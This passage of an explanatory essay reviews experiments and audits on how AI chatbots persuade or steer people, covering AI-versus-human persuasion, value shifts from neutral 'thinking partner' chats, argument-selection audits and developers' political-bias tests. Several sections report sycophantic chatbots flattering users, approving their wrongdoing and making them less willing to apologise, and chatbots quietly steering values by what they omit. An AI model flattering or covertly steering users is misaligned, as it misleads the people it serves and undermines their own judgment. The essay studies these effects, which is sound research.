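### Another person as the baseline

If an AI would replace a human campaigner, its effect should be compared with the campaigner's. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares the two in four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader, and rated the proposal again. They weren't told whether the persuader was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something non-political.

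All the persuaders argued for the same side, and the AI moved people by about 13 points relative to the control group. These are the results for the humans:

| Human persuaders | Shift relative to neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

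The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back after practising against the AI and studying its answers, and still trailed it by 4.1 points.

So the same AI has an effect of 13, 8 or 5 points, depending on whom or what it replaces. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly argue that the benefits and harms of persuasive AI depend on what it displaces, and they note that nobody yet knows how often it displaces human persuasion and how often it adds to it. There is some reason to think a human comparison represents ordinary life, since, as Yudkowsky noted, people normally form their views in the company of others. But those others aren't usually debaters with a cash bonus at stake. A skilled advocate also steers people, so subtracting the debater's effect measures only how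 much more the AI steers them.

Much of the AI's lead came from its speed. It wrote replies of nearly 300 words in under a second, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. In one condition, the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% CI −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI conditions, the average number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did.

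This seems to conflict with the trolley experiment, in which advice with reasons had no more effect than advice alone. The tasks may explain the difference, since facts about a policy can give someone a reason to change their mind, but few people think the bridge dilemma depends on a fact they haven't heard. The people in the trolley experiment also read only one short argument, while Hackenburg and colleagues' AI could answer objections for a quarter of an hour.

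In September 2026 the researchers contacted participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 people from the policy experiments who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers hadn't registered this follow-up in advance, but it was far larger and longer than Teng and colleagues' follow-up, which tracked 47 people for two weeks. It also included the control group, so ordinary changes of opinion over those months don't distort the results.

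In the fourth experiment, an AI or a professional canvasser asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect. These were single conversations, however, and people who use a chatbot every day may hear the same side again before the effect of the last conversation has faded. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as something still to test.

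## Experiments in which the AI was not given a side

Most people who ask a chatbot about a hard decision use an ordinary assistant that nobody has told to argue for one side. It may still influence them, because it has to choose which considerations to raise and how long to spend on each. Rahman and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can shift people's values even when it is instructed not to push them in any direction.

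### Three dilemmas and a thinking partner

They asked 200 American adults to give advice on three real dilemmas from Reddit posts, in which a person's own interests conflicted with obligations to others. One was the choice described earlier between a better-paid job in another city and a partner who wants to stay. In another, an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship wanted to become a personal trainer, but his stepfather wanted him to study law for the family's reputation. In the third, a 23-year-old had signed a lease two hours away, although he paid half his family's rent and provided most of the care for a younger sibling with a learning disability.

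Every participant worked through all three dilemmas, in varying order. Each time, they read the dilemma, wrote at least 30 words of advice and filled in a values questionnaire. They had no AI for the first and third dilemmas. For the second, 150 of them discussed it with GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash (50 people each) before writing their advice. These 150 could move on after five messages or ten minutes.

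The instructions made the chatbot a "thinking partner" that would help people reason about their recommendation, "never telling them what to recommend and never settling it for them". The instructions didn't name any values. Each conversation began with the same prewritten question about what was worth weighing, so that the chatbot couldn't start by agreeing with the participant's existing view.

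The remaining 50 people, the control group, read a fixed text of about 350 words. The researchers had produced it by asking the same three models to restate the considerations in the dilemma and merging the results. The text appeared in the same window, also under the label "Thinking partner", but readers couldn't reply.

### Personal and social focus

Each questionnaire was a different third of the PVQ-RR, with one portrait for each of Schwartz's 19 values. People rated how similar they were to each portrait from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me). In a pilot with 100 people, average scores for some groups of values differed from one third to another by up to 0.37 points, about the size of the effect the study later found. The researchers rotated the order of the thirds in the same way in all four groups of participants so that these differences couldn't create a gap between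 the groups.

Schwartz's circle of values has a personal side and a social side. The personal side consists of openness to change, which includes independence and pleasure, and self-enhancement, which covers success and power. The social side consists of conservation, which includes security and tradition, and self-transcendence, which is concern for the welfare of others. The study's main measure, personal focus, is

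(4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) / 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) / 10,

where the weights are the numbers of portraits. This is simply the average rating of seven personal portraits minus the average rating of ten social ones. Someone who averages 4.0 on the personal portraits and 4.4 on the social ones scores −0.4.

### A shift that faded within minutes

All four groups started slightly on the social side, with averages between −0.29 and −0.47. After the second dilemma, the three chatbot groups had moved to the personal side. Relative to the group that read the fixed text, personal focus rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini (d = 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37). The differences between the three chatbots were small enough to be due to chance. The effects were about as large as those in earlier experiments that deliberately targeted people's values.

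Most of the shift came from self-enhancement, which each questionnaire measured with only three portraits. The researchers didn't score which option people recommended, so we don't know whether those who had talked with a chatbot were more likely to advise taking the better-paid job.

After the third dilemma, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and +0.08, and none was statistically significant. That phase took about six minutes, so the effect faded quickly. About two-thirds of the narrowing came from the chatbot groups moving back towards their starting point. The rest came from the control group, whose personal focus rose by another 0.11 points.

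The shift may not have disappeared completely. With 50 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two chatbots only if the difference was at least about 0.37 points, and the comparisons with the control group are about as precise. The study could easily have missed a lasting shift of 0.2 points. Participants had also moved on to a different dilemma, and nobody asked them to think about the second one again. If they had thought about it again, their priorities might have shifted back.

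Even a shift that lasts a few minutes can matter if the person makes a decision during that time. Rahman and colleagues point out that it also matters if an AI system asks people about their values straight after a conversation so that it can act on their answers.

### Conversation compared with reading

Both groups read text written by an AI, so the comparison isolates the effect of conversation, which differed from reading in several ways. The fixed text only restated the dilemma, while the chatbots could raise new considerations. People in the chatbot groups had to put their thoughts into words before they started their advice. They also spent longer on the second phase, about 12 to 14 minutes compared with 9 for the readers. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group matched for time and can't separate the effect of the exchange from the effect of extra reflection.

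Suppose the study had included a group that thought about the dilemma alone, in writing, for as long as the conversations lasted. Judging by the paper's other figures, personal focus rose by about 0.5 points in the chatbot groups during the second phase and by about 0.1 among the readers. If people reflecting alone had also risen by 0.5, the chatbots would have had no effect beyond making people think for longer. If they had risen by 0.1, the whole gap of 0.4 would be due to talking with an AI. If they had fallen by 0.2, the chatbots would have shifted people by 0.7 relative to reflecting alone, and the fixed text would have shifted its readers by 0.3 in the same direction. The published comparison subtracts out that 0.3 because it measures the chatbot groups against the readers.

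Longer reflection may well explain much of the result. In each dilemma, someone may have to give up what they want for other people's sake, and advisers who think for longer may come to sympathise with that person. The control group's gradual rise in personal focus fits this explanation, although practice with the questionnaire could also have caused it.

Rahman and colleagues suspect instead that the models' own priorities caused the shift. Earlier audits found that commercial models tend to express priorities typical of Western, educated and rich societies, which put more weight on personal achievement. That would explain why three companies' chatbots moved people in the same direction. But this explanation relies on those audits, not on an analysis of which values the chatbots emphasised in these conversations. A group reflecting alone would help test this explanation too, because a shift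 that also occurred without AI couldn't come from the models' priorities.

The study also has narrower limits. Participants advised strangers, and all three dilemmas set personal interests against social ones. Someone discussing their own marriage might talk longer, reveal more and return to the chatbot the next day. Rahman and colleagues suggest that this could produce a larger or longer-lasting shift.

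### Moving in the same direction without becoming alike

A chatbot can move everyone the same way without making their values more similar. For example, if one person goes from −1.0 to −0.6 and another from 0.5 to 0.9, both have moved by 0.4, but they are still 1.5 points apart.

The researchers tested for convergence by measuring how far each person's profile of values was from the average profile of the rest of their group. They separated the direction of a profile (which values a person puts above others) from its magnitude (how strongly they do so). They found no sign that directions converged. Immediately after the conversations, directions had become slightly more spread out relative to the control group (p = 0.037).

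After the third dilemma, however, people in the chatbot groups had become more alike in magnitude. Relative to the control group, their spread had shrunk by 39% of its original size, partly because profiles in the control group had become more varied. It's unclear why the change appeared only after the average shift had faded.

The advice didn't become more uniform either, but it did resemble the conversations. The researchers compared each participant's advice with the chatbot's messages to that participant and with its messages in a "yoked" conversation, in which someone else discussed the same dilemma with the same model. The share of the advice's main words that also appeared in the chatbot's messages was 5 to 7 percentage points higher for the participant's own conversation. The advice was also closer in meaning to that conversation than to the yoked one.

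Rahman and colleagues interpret this as people taking up words and ideas from the chatbot. That is plausible, but the ideas can also come from the participant. Someone who already thinks the partner's unhappiness at work is the main issue will mention it to the chatbot, get a reply that discusses it, and then include it in their advice. Also comparing the advice with the participant's own messages would help to separate the two explanations. In any case, people who reused more of their conversation didn't show larger value shifts.

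People's impressions of the chatbot also did not predict how much their values shifted. Participants rated it on seven measures, including trust, likeability and the quality of its answers. Together these ratings explained 7.5% of the variation in the shifts, but seven unrelated ratings would be expected to explain nearly 5% by chance in a sample of 150. Users therefore probably could not protect themselves just by watching for a chatbot they find unusually persuasive. However, ordinary fluctuation in people's scores would make a weak relationship hard to detect.

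### An AI that takes the user's side

People who bring a personal conflict to a chatbot already have a side, and the chatbot may take it. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users or flatter them sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports how 11 models responded to 2,000 Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models approved of the poster's actions in 51% of cases.

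They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written such a post and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title gives the chatbot's instructions. One version was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". So neither version favoured a position on any general issue, but each was told whether to approve of the user.

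Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to make amends, for example by apologising. These are the differences between people who got the flattering AI and people who got the critical one:

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, first experiment | +2.04 | −1.45 |
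| Imagined conflict, second experiment | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they had firmer opinions about events they had lived through. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those with the critical AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those with the flattering one. But participants trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again.

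These outcomes are judgments and intentions about one conflict rather than values.

### Steering by holding people still

As in other studies that compare AIs pushing in opposite directions, the half-point gap in the live experiment can't show whether the flattering AI lowered people's willingness to make amends or the critical AI raised it. Cheng and colleagues explain that they didn't include a neutral chatbot because people often took neutral replies as approval. A group that thought about the conflict without AI would have avoided this problem.

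Participants also gave their ratings only after the conversation, so we don't know whether the flattering AI made anyone less willing to apologise than they had been at the start. It could have had a negative effect without doing so, by preventing a rise in willingness that would have happened without it. Suppose someone's willingness to make amends is 4 on the evening after a quarrel. If they thought about it alone, they would start to see the other person's point of view and reach 5. But a chatbot assures them they did nothing wrong, and they stay at 4. The before-and-after change is 0, but the induced shift is 4 − 5 = −1.

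This kind of steering is especially hard to notice. The person can truthfully say that the chatbot didn't change their mind, and the conversation may contain no argument they hadn't already thought of. In an exploratory analysis, Cheng and colleagues found that the flattering AI was less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. This suggests that it could keep people from changing their minds by leaving out what might have persuaded them.

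*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows how an agreeable AI can keep even a perfectly rational person from learning. In the experiment, 557 people tried to discover a rule for sequences of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many sequences that obey it also fit narrower guesses, such as "even numbers going up by two". In each of three rounds, participants stated a guess and an AI gave them another sequence.

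Suppose everyone in a large group thinks there is an 80% chance that the rule is "going up by two" and a 20% chance that it is just "even numbers". Accordingly, 80% of them tell the AI the first guess and 20% tell it the second. The AI answers each person with a sequence that fits their guess. If one in ten sequences of even numbers happens to go up by two, then 82% of the group see a sequence that does. Assuming that the AI chose it without regard to their guess, they become about 98% sure of the wrong rule. The other 18% see a sequence that rules it out. The group's average confidence in the wrong rule is therefore

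0.82 × 0.976 + 0.18 × 0 = 0.80,

exactly what it was before. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of rules. The average belief doesn't move, although most individuals have become more certain. Had the AI drawn its examples from the true rule, only a tenth of the group would have seen a sequence going up by two, and average confidence in the wrong rule would have dropped to about 10%. Compared with that baseline, the agreeable AI raised it by 70 percentage points without changing it at all.

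In the experiment, 29.5% of participants found the rule when the AI gave them random even numbers, compared with 5.9% of those who used ordinary GPT-5.1, which had no instructions about how to choose its examples. More people dropped out of the random-number group before giving a final confidence rating, but even if all of them had failed to find the rule, the group's success rate would still have been about 25%.

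The experiment had no group without AI, and people working alone might not have done much better. In the psychologist Peter Wason's original version of the task, participants proposed their own sequences and mostly chose ones that fitted their guess. GPT-5.1 may therefore have held people back compared with a source of random examples, but left them about where they would have ended up alone. The task also concerns a fact about numbers, whereas there may be no correct answer when people reflect on their values.

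### Adding a group that didn't chat

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included the missing comparison with people who did not talk to an AI. They gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to give to a stranger and whether to support a public policy. Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to talk to an ordinary AI, to talk to one instructed to be more flattering, or to have no conversation before making their final choice.

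The ordinary AI was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. Yet people who started out leaning in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without AI. Most of the 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed had expected the sycophancy to push people further the way they already leaned.

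The more flattering AI favoured the user's side by 59 percentage points and brought people together less than the other AI did, but it didn't drive them significantly further apart than they would have been with no conversation (p = 0.34). The choice of baseline is therefore important, because someone who compared only the two AIs would correctly conclude that flattery pushes people towards their initial leaning, but might wrongly assume that users of the flattering AI ended up more extreme than people without one.

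Conlon and Schwardmann think the AI's information had more effect than its flattery. On questions with a correct answer, talking with the ordinary AI improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. They found no evidence that extra thinking time explained their results. A chatbot that mostly agrees may still point out something the user had overlooked, but the AI in the number task rarely did so.

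The evidence on political attitudes also depends on which AI people used. In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 3,285 people and four political topics. Batista and Griffiths report that brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain, while Conlon and Schwardmann note that standard models had no effect.

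Conlon and Schwardmann's main measure can't detect the kind of shift that Rahman and colleagues found, because it compares people who lean one way with people who lean the other. If an AI moved both groups equally towards personal interests, the distance between them would stay the same. Comparing the average choice with and without AI would reveal such a shift, if the researchers did this separately for each type of decision so that opposite shifts didn't cancel out.

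## Auditing which arguments an AI selects

Rahman and colleagues could only suspect that the models' own priorities caused the shift they found, because they didn't analyse which considerations the chatbots had raised. An argument-selection audit analyses those considerations. It measures what an AI tells people rather than what they come to value, so it needs no participants or control group.

### How an audit works

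Researchers first choose a question, such as whether to take the better-paid job in another city. They list the considerations that bear on it and decide how to recognise each one in a text. They then put the question to the AI many times, because its answers can vary. For each answer, they record which considerations the AI raises, which it omits, which it puts first and how much text it gives to each. Finally, they compare the results with a reference set, which lists how much attention each consideration should get.

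Suppose there are three considerations, and the researchers measure the share of the text about each:

| Consideration | Reference | AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 50% | 65% | +15 |
| Relationship | 30% | 25% | −5 |
| Friends and family nearby | 20% | 10% | −10 |

A common summary is the total variation distance, which adds up the differences, ignoring their signs, and halves the total:

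½ (0.15 + 0.05 + 0.10) = 0.15.

To match the reference, the AI would have to move 15% of its text from the career to the other two considerations. A distance of 0 means a perfect match, and 1 means no overlap.

This number doesn't show which topics the AI overemphasizes or whether individual answers are balanced. An AI with shares of 35%, 45% and 20% would also score 0.15, although it mentions the career less than the reference does. If half the answers discussed only the career and the other half never mentioned it, the average could match the reference exactly, yet no user would get a balanced answer. Small samples also inflate the distance. If the researchers classified only 20 separate passages, an AI whose true shares matched the reference would still score about 0.12 on average by chance. With 1,000 passages, that falls to about 0.02.

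The last step is to vary what the user says. Half the questions might add "I'm leaning towards taking the job" and half "I'm leaning towards staying". If the AI's shares are 75%, 20% and 5% for the first group and 40%, 45% and 15% for the second, the distance between them is 0.35. The researchers don't need a reference set for this, because they are comparing the AI's answers with each other.

Researchers at the University of British Columbia did the early steps of such an audit in July 2023. According to t3n's *ChatGPT, Deepseek, Llama, Claude*, they used 14 prompts on nine environmental problems and examined about 1,500 answers from ChatGPT and Claude. When asked who was most vulnerable, the chatbots often left out women and people of colour. They rarely mentioned investors among those responsible, and never suggested degrowth, a planned reduction in production and consumption. The researchers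 saw this as a sign of excessive caution, but someone who thinks degrowth would be harmful might not see its absence as a flaw.

### Accurate summaries that shifted opinions

An audit of text can't show whether readers' opinions change. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do by having 1,912 Americans read summaries of two historical events. One was the Seattle General Strike of 1919, which involved 65,000 workers. The other was a series of student protests in 1968, led by the Third World Liberation Front, for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour.

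The researchers randomly assigned each participant to read Wikipedia summaries or one of three versions written by OpenAI's GPT-4o. For the default version, they told GPT-4o to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they used survey data to give it liberal or conservative opinions. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored their answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

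| Summaries | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

So the default summaries had about half the effect of summaries GPT-4o wrote from a liberal point of view. GPT-4o's default summaries of similar events, including anti-union protests, also tended to have a liberal framing.

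The evidence that the default summaries had an effect is weaker than the table suggests. Shu and colleagues found no significant effect when they analyzed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately. This could be because smaller groups give less precise estimates, but a further analysis found moderate support for no effect in each group, which is hard to reconcile with an average effect of 0.10 across everyone. The evidence for the liberal framing is stronger, because that framing moved all three groups by about 0.2.

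Everyone in the experiment read a summary before answering the questions. If people who read no summary would have averaged 3.57, then the default summaries had no effect, and Wikipedia made its readers slightly more conservative.

The texts differed in how memorable they were as well as in their slant. In *Generating the Past* (Karell, Shu and colleagues, 2025), the same team found that people remembered more facts from AI summaries than from Wikipedia articles. Readers of the default summaries may have become more sympathetic to the strikers partly because they learned more about what happened.

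Karell told PsyPost, in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that he was a little surprised to find any effect. He thinks the effect probably appeared because few people knew much about these events, and that summaries of the September 11 attacks would have had no effect. If he is right, the same skew in an AI's text could strongly affect a reader who is new to the subject but not one who already knows it.

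### The writer's own draft as a reference

When someone asks an AI to edit a draft, the draft is a natural reference because it shows what the person meant to say. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) used drafts this way in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They asked nine language models to improve people's social media posts, or to turn people's arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics, and told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning.

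Five classifiers then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) by comparing it with human-written texts on both sides. The measure of bias was the edited score minus the original score, averaged over equal numbers of posts for and against. This average distinguishes a slant from added emphasis. If an editor makes every post more forceful, a favourable post might rise from 0.7 to 0.8 and an unfavourable one fall from 0.3 to 0.2, and the changes cancel out. If the unfavourable post instead rises to 0.35, the average change is +0.075, a slant in favour.

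In the main analysis, Google's Gemma 3 moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, and the other models mostly did the same. Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded edits that reversed a post's stance because few people would publish them, but including them gave similar results. The topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so part of the pattern may come from a tendency towards positive wording rather than a political bias.

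Asking a model for its opinion does not reliably predict these edits, although it is much easier than auditing them. The correlation between stated opinions and edits was only 0.41, so opinions account for about 17% of the variation in how models edit. On atheism, the models expressed favourable opinions but edited people's posts in the opposite direction.

No human readers took part, so the researchers simulated how the edits might spread. In their model, a person's opinion is a weighted average of their starting opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions they see in other people's posts. The AI changes each posted opinion *x* to *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν, which pulls it towards a fixed point ν. Because this is a simulation, the researchers can run the same network with and without the AI and observe both outcomes. In the simplest version, the final shift in average opinion is the AI's one-off change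 to people's starting opinions multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)).

With λ = 0.3 and *m* = 0.8, the multiplier is about 1.6, so edits that move posts by 0.05 eventually move the population by 0.08. In simulations on real social networks, the multiplier reached 8.9. The simple formula gives a multiplier that high only if people give their own starting opinion a weight of about 0.1 or less. The model assumes that people respond to edited posts as they would to a friend's own words.

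### One line in the instructions

Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited a feature on X that lets users ask Grok, X's chatbot, to explain a post. They asked Grok for context five times on each of 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts. Every answer contained three claims, and another AI model classified all 1,170 of them.

For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. Grok was an estimated 24 percentage points more likely to support a pro-life post than a pro-choice one (95% interval 9 to 38).

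To find the cause of the imbalance, the researchers removed X's four guidelines for the feature one at a time. The imbalance stopped being statistically significant only when they removed the guideline for Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives". The posts stayed the same throughout, so differences in how much evidence supported their claims can't explain the change. The audit covers one topic and posts from 2016, but it is unusual in identifying the instruction that produced a skew, which a company could act on.

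### Favouring what is already in place

An AI can also treat the same arguments differently depending on which option is already in place. Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović of the University of Waterloo tested this with policies that trade lower emissions against something else. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) gives the example of a political staffer who asks whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate, which would lose 1% of their emissions savings. The chatbot recommends against the pause, but if the pause is already policy and the staffer asks whether to repeal it, the same chatbot recommends keeping it.

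The researchers wrote 24 scenarios and varied the size of the trade-off from 1% to 100%, presenting each policy once as new and once as existing. That made 4,800 prompts for each of six chatbots. The chatbots recommended going ahead about 70% of the time when the policy already existed and about 34% of the time when it was new. Anthropocene Magazine's *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (2026) reports that they were 7.5 times more likely to recommend staying the course, but 7.5 is a ratio of odds. The probability roughly doubled. (The two percentages alone give an odds ratio of about 4.5. The higher figure probably comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between scenarios.)

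The bias appeared whether the existing policy helped or harmed the climate, so it isn't a hidden view about emissions. It may have more than one cause. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes a study in which models facing moral dilemmas preferred inaction more strongly than people do, and their answers also depended on whether a question was worded for "yes" or "no". A chatbot that tends to say "no" would reject both a proposal to introduce a policy and a proposal to repeal it, so it would seem to favour the status quo. Also asking "should we keep it?" would distinguish a preference for the status quo from a tendency to say "no".

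Some preference for existing policies is also reasonable, since people have already adapted to them and change is disruptive. But the scenarios were otherwise the same, and a difference of 36 percentage points is large. These results concern the chatbots' recommendations. To learn how a chatbot steers someone who asks only for things to consider, researchers would need to code how much space the same answers give to the risks of change.

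The Waterloo team also varied what users said about themselves. The chatbots were about four times more likely to recommend an electric car to someone who said they had owned one before. That could be flattery or a sensible inference about what the person needs, and the researchers call the finding tentative.

### The developers' own tests

AI companies have published tests of political even-handedness that use a similar paired method. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same kind of request from opposing political sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. An AI grader checks whether the two answers are equally helpful, detailed and well supported. A model that wrote three paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

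In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own answers as well as its competitors'. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), which reuses the 1,350 pairs, warns that a grader may favour the style of a related model. Anthropic regraded a sample with GPT-5, which agreed with Claude on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed on 85%. This is reassuring, but two AI models can agree because they overlook the same things. The two graders differed over Llama 4 because, according to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

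The main score can't detect an AI that reinforces whatever its users already believe. A chatbot that gave supporters of gun control an excellent case for it, and opponents an equally good case against it, would score perfectly, although each user would hear only their own side. A separate measure in the same test addresses this by recording how often answers acknowledge opposing views. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest rate, at 46%. However, many of the prompts asked for persuasive essays or jokes, where leaving out the other side is often appropriate.

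OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test that comes closer to an argument-selection audit. It has about 500 questions, which cover each of 100 topics from five points of view, ranging from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. GPT-5 grades the answers for five kinds of bias. One is "asymmetric coverage", emphasising one legitimate perspective or leaving others out when the user hasn't asked for a one-sided answer. Another is escalation, in which the model amplifies the user's stance.

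OpenAI found little political bias in answers to neutral or slightly slanted questions and moderate bias in answers to emotionally charged ones. Strongly worded liberal questions had the largest effect on bias. Asymmetric coverage was among the three most common problems. The company estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias, but most ChatGPT responses have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a hundred were political, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased.

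Both tests concern politics, so neither would show how much a chatbot says about a career compared with a relationship when someone asks for help with their own life.

### Every reference set is a selection

In the job example, the AI's answers scored 0.15 against shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. If the researchers had decided that all three considerations deserved equal space, the same answers would have scored 0.32. If they had instead taken the shares from interviews with people who had faced this choice, and those people had discussed the considerations in the same proportions as the AI, the score would have been zero.

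An audit that uses an existing text as its standard still depends on someone's choice of arguments, because the text's writers selected what to include. Auditing an AI against Wikipedia, for example, relies on the judgment of Wikipedia's editors. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026), which uses AI models to judge the neutrality of both encyclopedias, takes its definition of neutrality from Wikipedia's own policy. To check that this didn't favour Wikipedia, the researchers had the models judge 100 pairs of articles again without the definition. The models then had to rely on whatever idea of neutrality they learned in training, which Wikipedia may also have shaped.

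Public opinion is another possible standard. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) objects that nobody has argued that the distribution of human opinion is neutral. It proposes looking for answers that people on both sides of an issue approve of. That way, neither side can set the standard alone. But people may approve of an answer because it flatters them or leaves out a point that neither side wants to hear.

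A departure from the reference can also be an improvement. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) compares 41,331 AI summaries with their source news articles. An audit that treated each article as the reference would count a less partisan summary as a distortion.

Testing for equal treatment has a similar problem. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) tests whether models treat matched subjects, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, alike. This works only if a fair writer would be equally positive about both, which a historian might dispute. Wikipedia instead requires proportional coverage, so someone has to judge how much coverage each view deserves. Length is also a poor measure of importance. For someone deciding whether to move, one sentence about their partner being unable to leave because of shared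 custody of a child may matter more than four paragraphs about salary.

### Connecting the text to the reader

An AI's arguments can favour one side without shifting users toward it. In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the ordinary AI favoured the side each user already leaned toward, yet it brought users with opposite leanings closer together.

To estimate how an AI's selection of arguments affects people, researchers would need to know how much each argument moves them. They could list, say, 12 considerations about the job offer and show each participant six chosen at random, in random order and in similar wording. They would then measure the participant's decision and general values. About half the participants would see any given consideration, so comparing them with the other half would give its average effect.

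Shu and colleagues randomly assigned whole summaries, so their experiment shows that a text as a whole can shift opinion. The summaries could differ in facts, wording and order at once, so the experiment can't identify which of these mattered.

With an effect for each consideration, researchers could turn an audit into a forecast. If the AI raises consideration *k* in a share *a*ₖ of its answers, the reference share is *r*ₖ, and raising it moves people by *e*ₖ on average, the predicted shift is

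Σₖ (aₖ − rₖ) eₖ.

Here are some invented figures for willingness to take the job, on a seven-point scale:

| Consideration | AI raises it | Reference | Effect of raising it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 95% | 90% | +0.2 | +0.01 |
| Relationship | 60% | 90% | −0.3 | +0.09 |
| Friends and family nearby | 30% | 60% | −0.1 | +0.03 |

The AI would make people 0.13 points more willing to take the job than an adviser who followed the reference set, almost entirely because of the arguments it leaves out. The formula assumes that each argument has the same effect whatever else people hear. Researchers could check this with the random selections, then give another group the AI's real answers. If those people moved by much more than 0.13 points, the AI's tone or wording would probably account for the rest.

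The forecast still compares the AI with an adviser who follows the reference set. To compare the AI with unassisted reflection, the experiment would need a group of people who received no arguments and wrote down their own. If most of them thought of the relationship without help, an AI's failure to mention it might hardly change people's decisions.

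## Reading value shifts from conversation logs without a control group

A conversation log contains what an AI wrote and how the user replied, so it may record steering as it happens. Logs also cover situations that no experimenter could set up, such as someone asking a chatbot hundreds of questions about whether to leave a marriage. But nobody gives these users a values questionnaire before or after the conversation, and there is no control group.

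In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. Claude.ai is the consumer version of Anthropic's chatbot, and some of the researchers work at Anthropic. They looked for "disempowerment", which is narrower than steering because it covers only influence that leaves people worse informed or less true to their own values.

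### What the study tried to detect

Suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. A chatbot might convince them that the forest is only scrubland, which Sharma and colleagues call reality distortion. It might draft a public comment that doesn't express their position, which is action distortion. In value judgment distortion, the person understands the facts and cares about the forest, but the chatbot pressures them into thinking that economic needs should come first.

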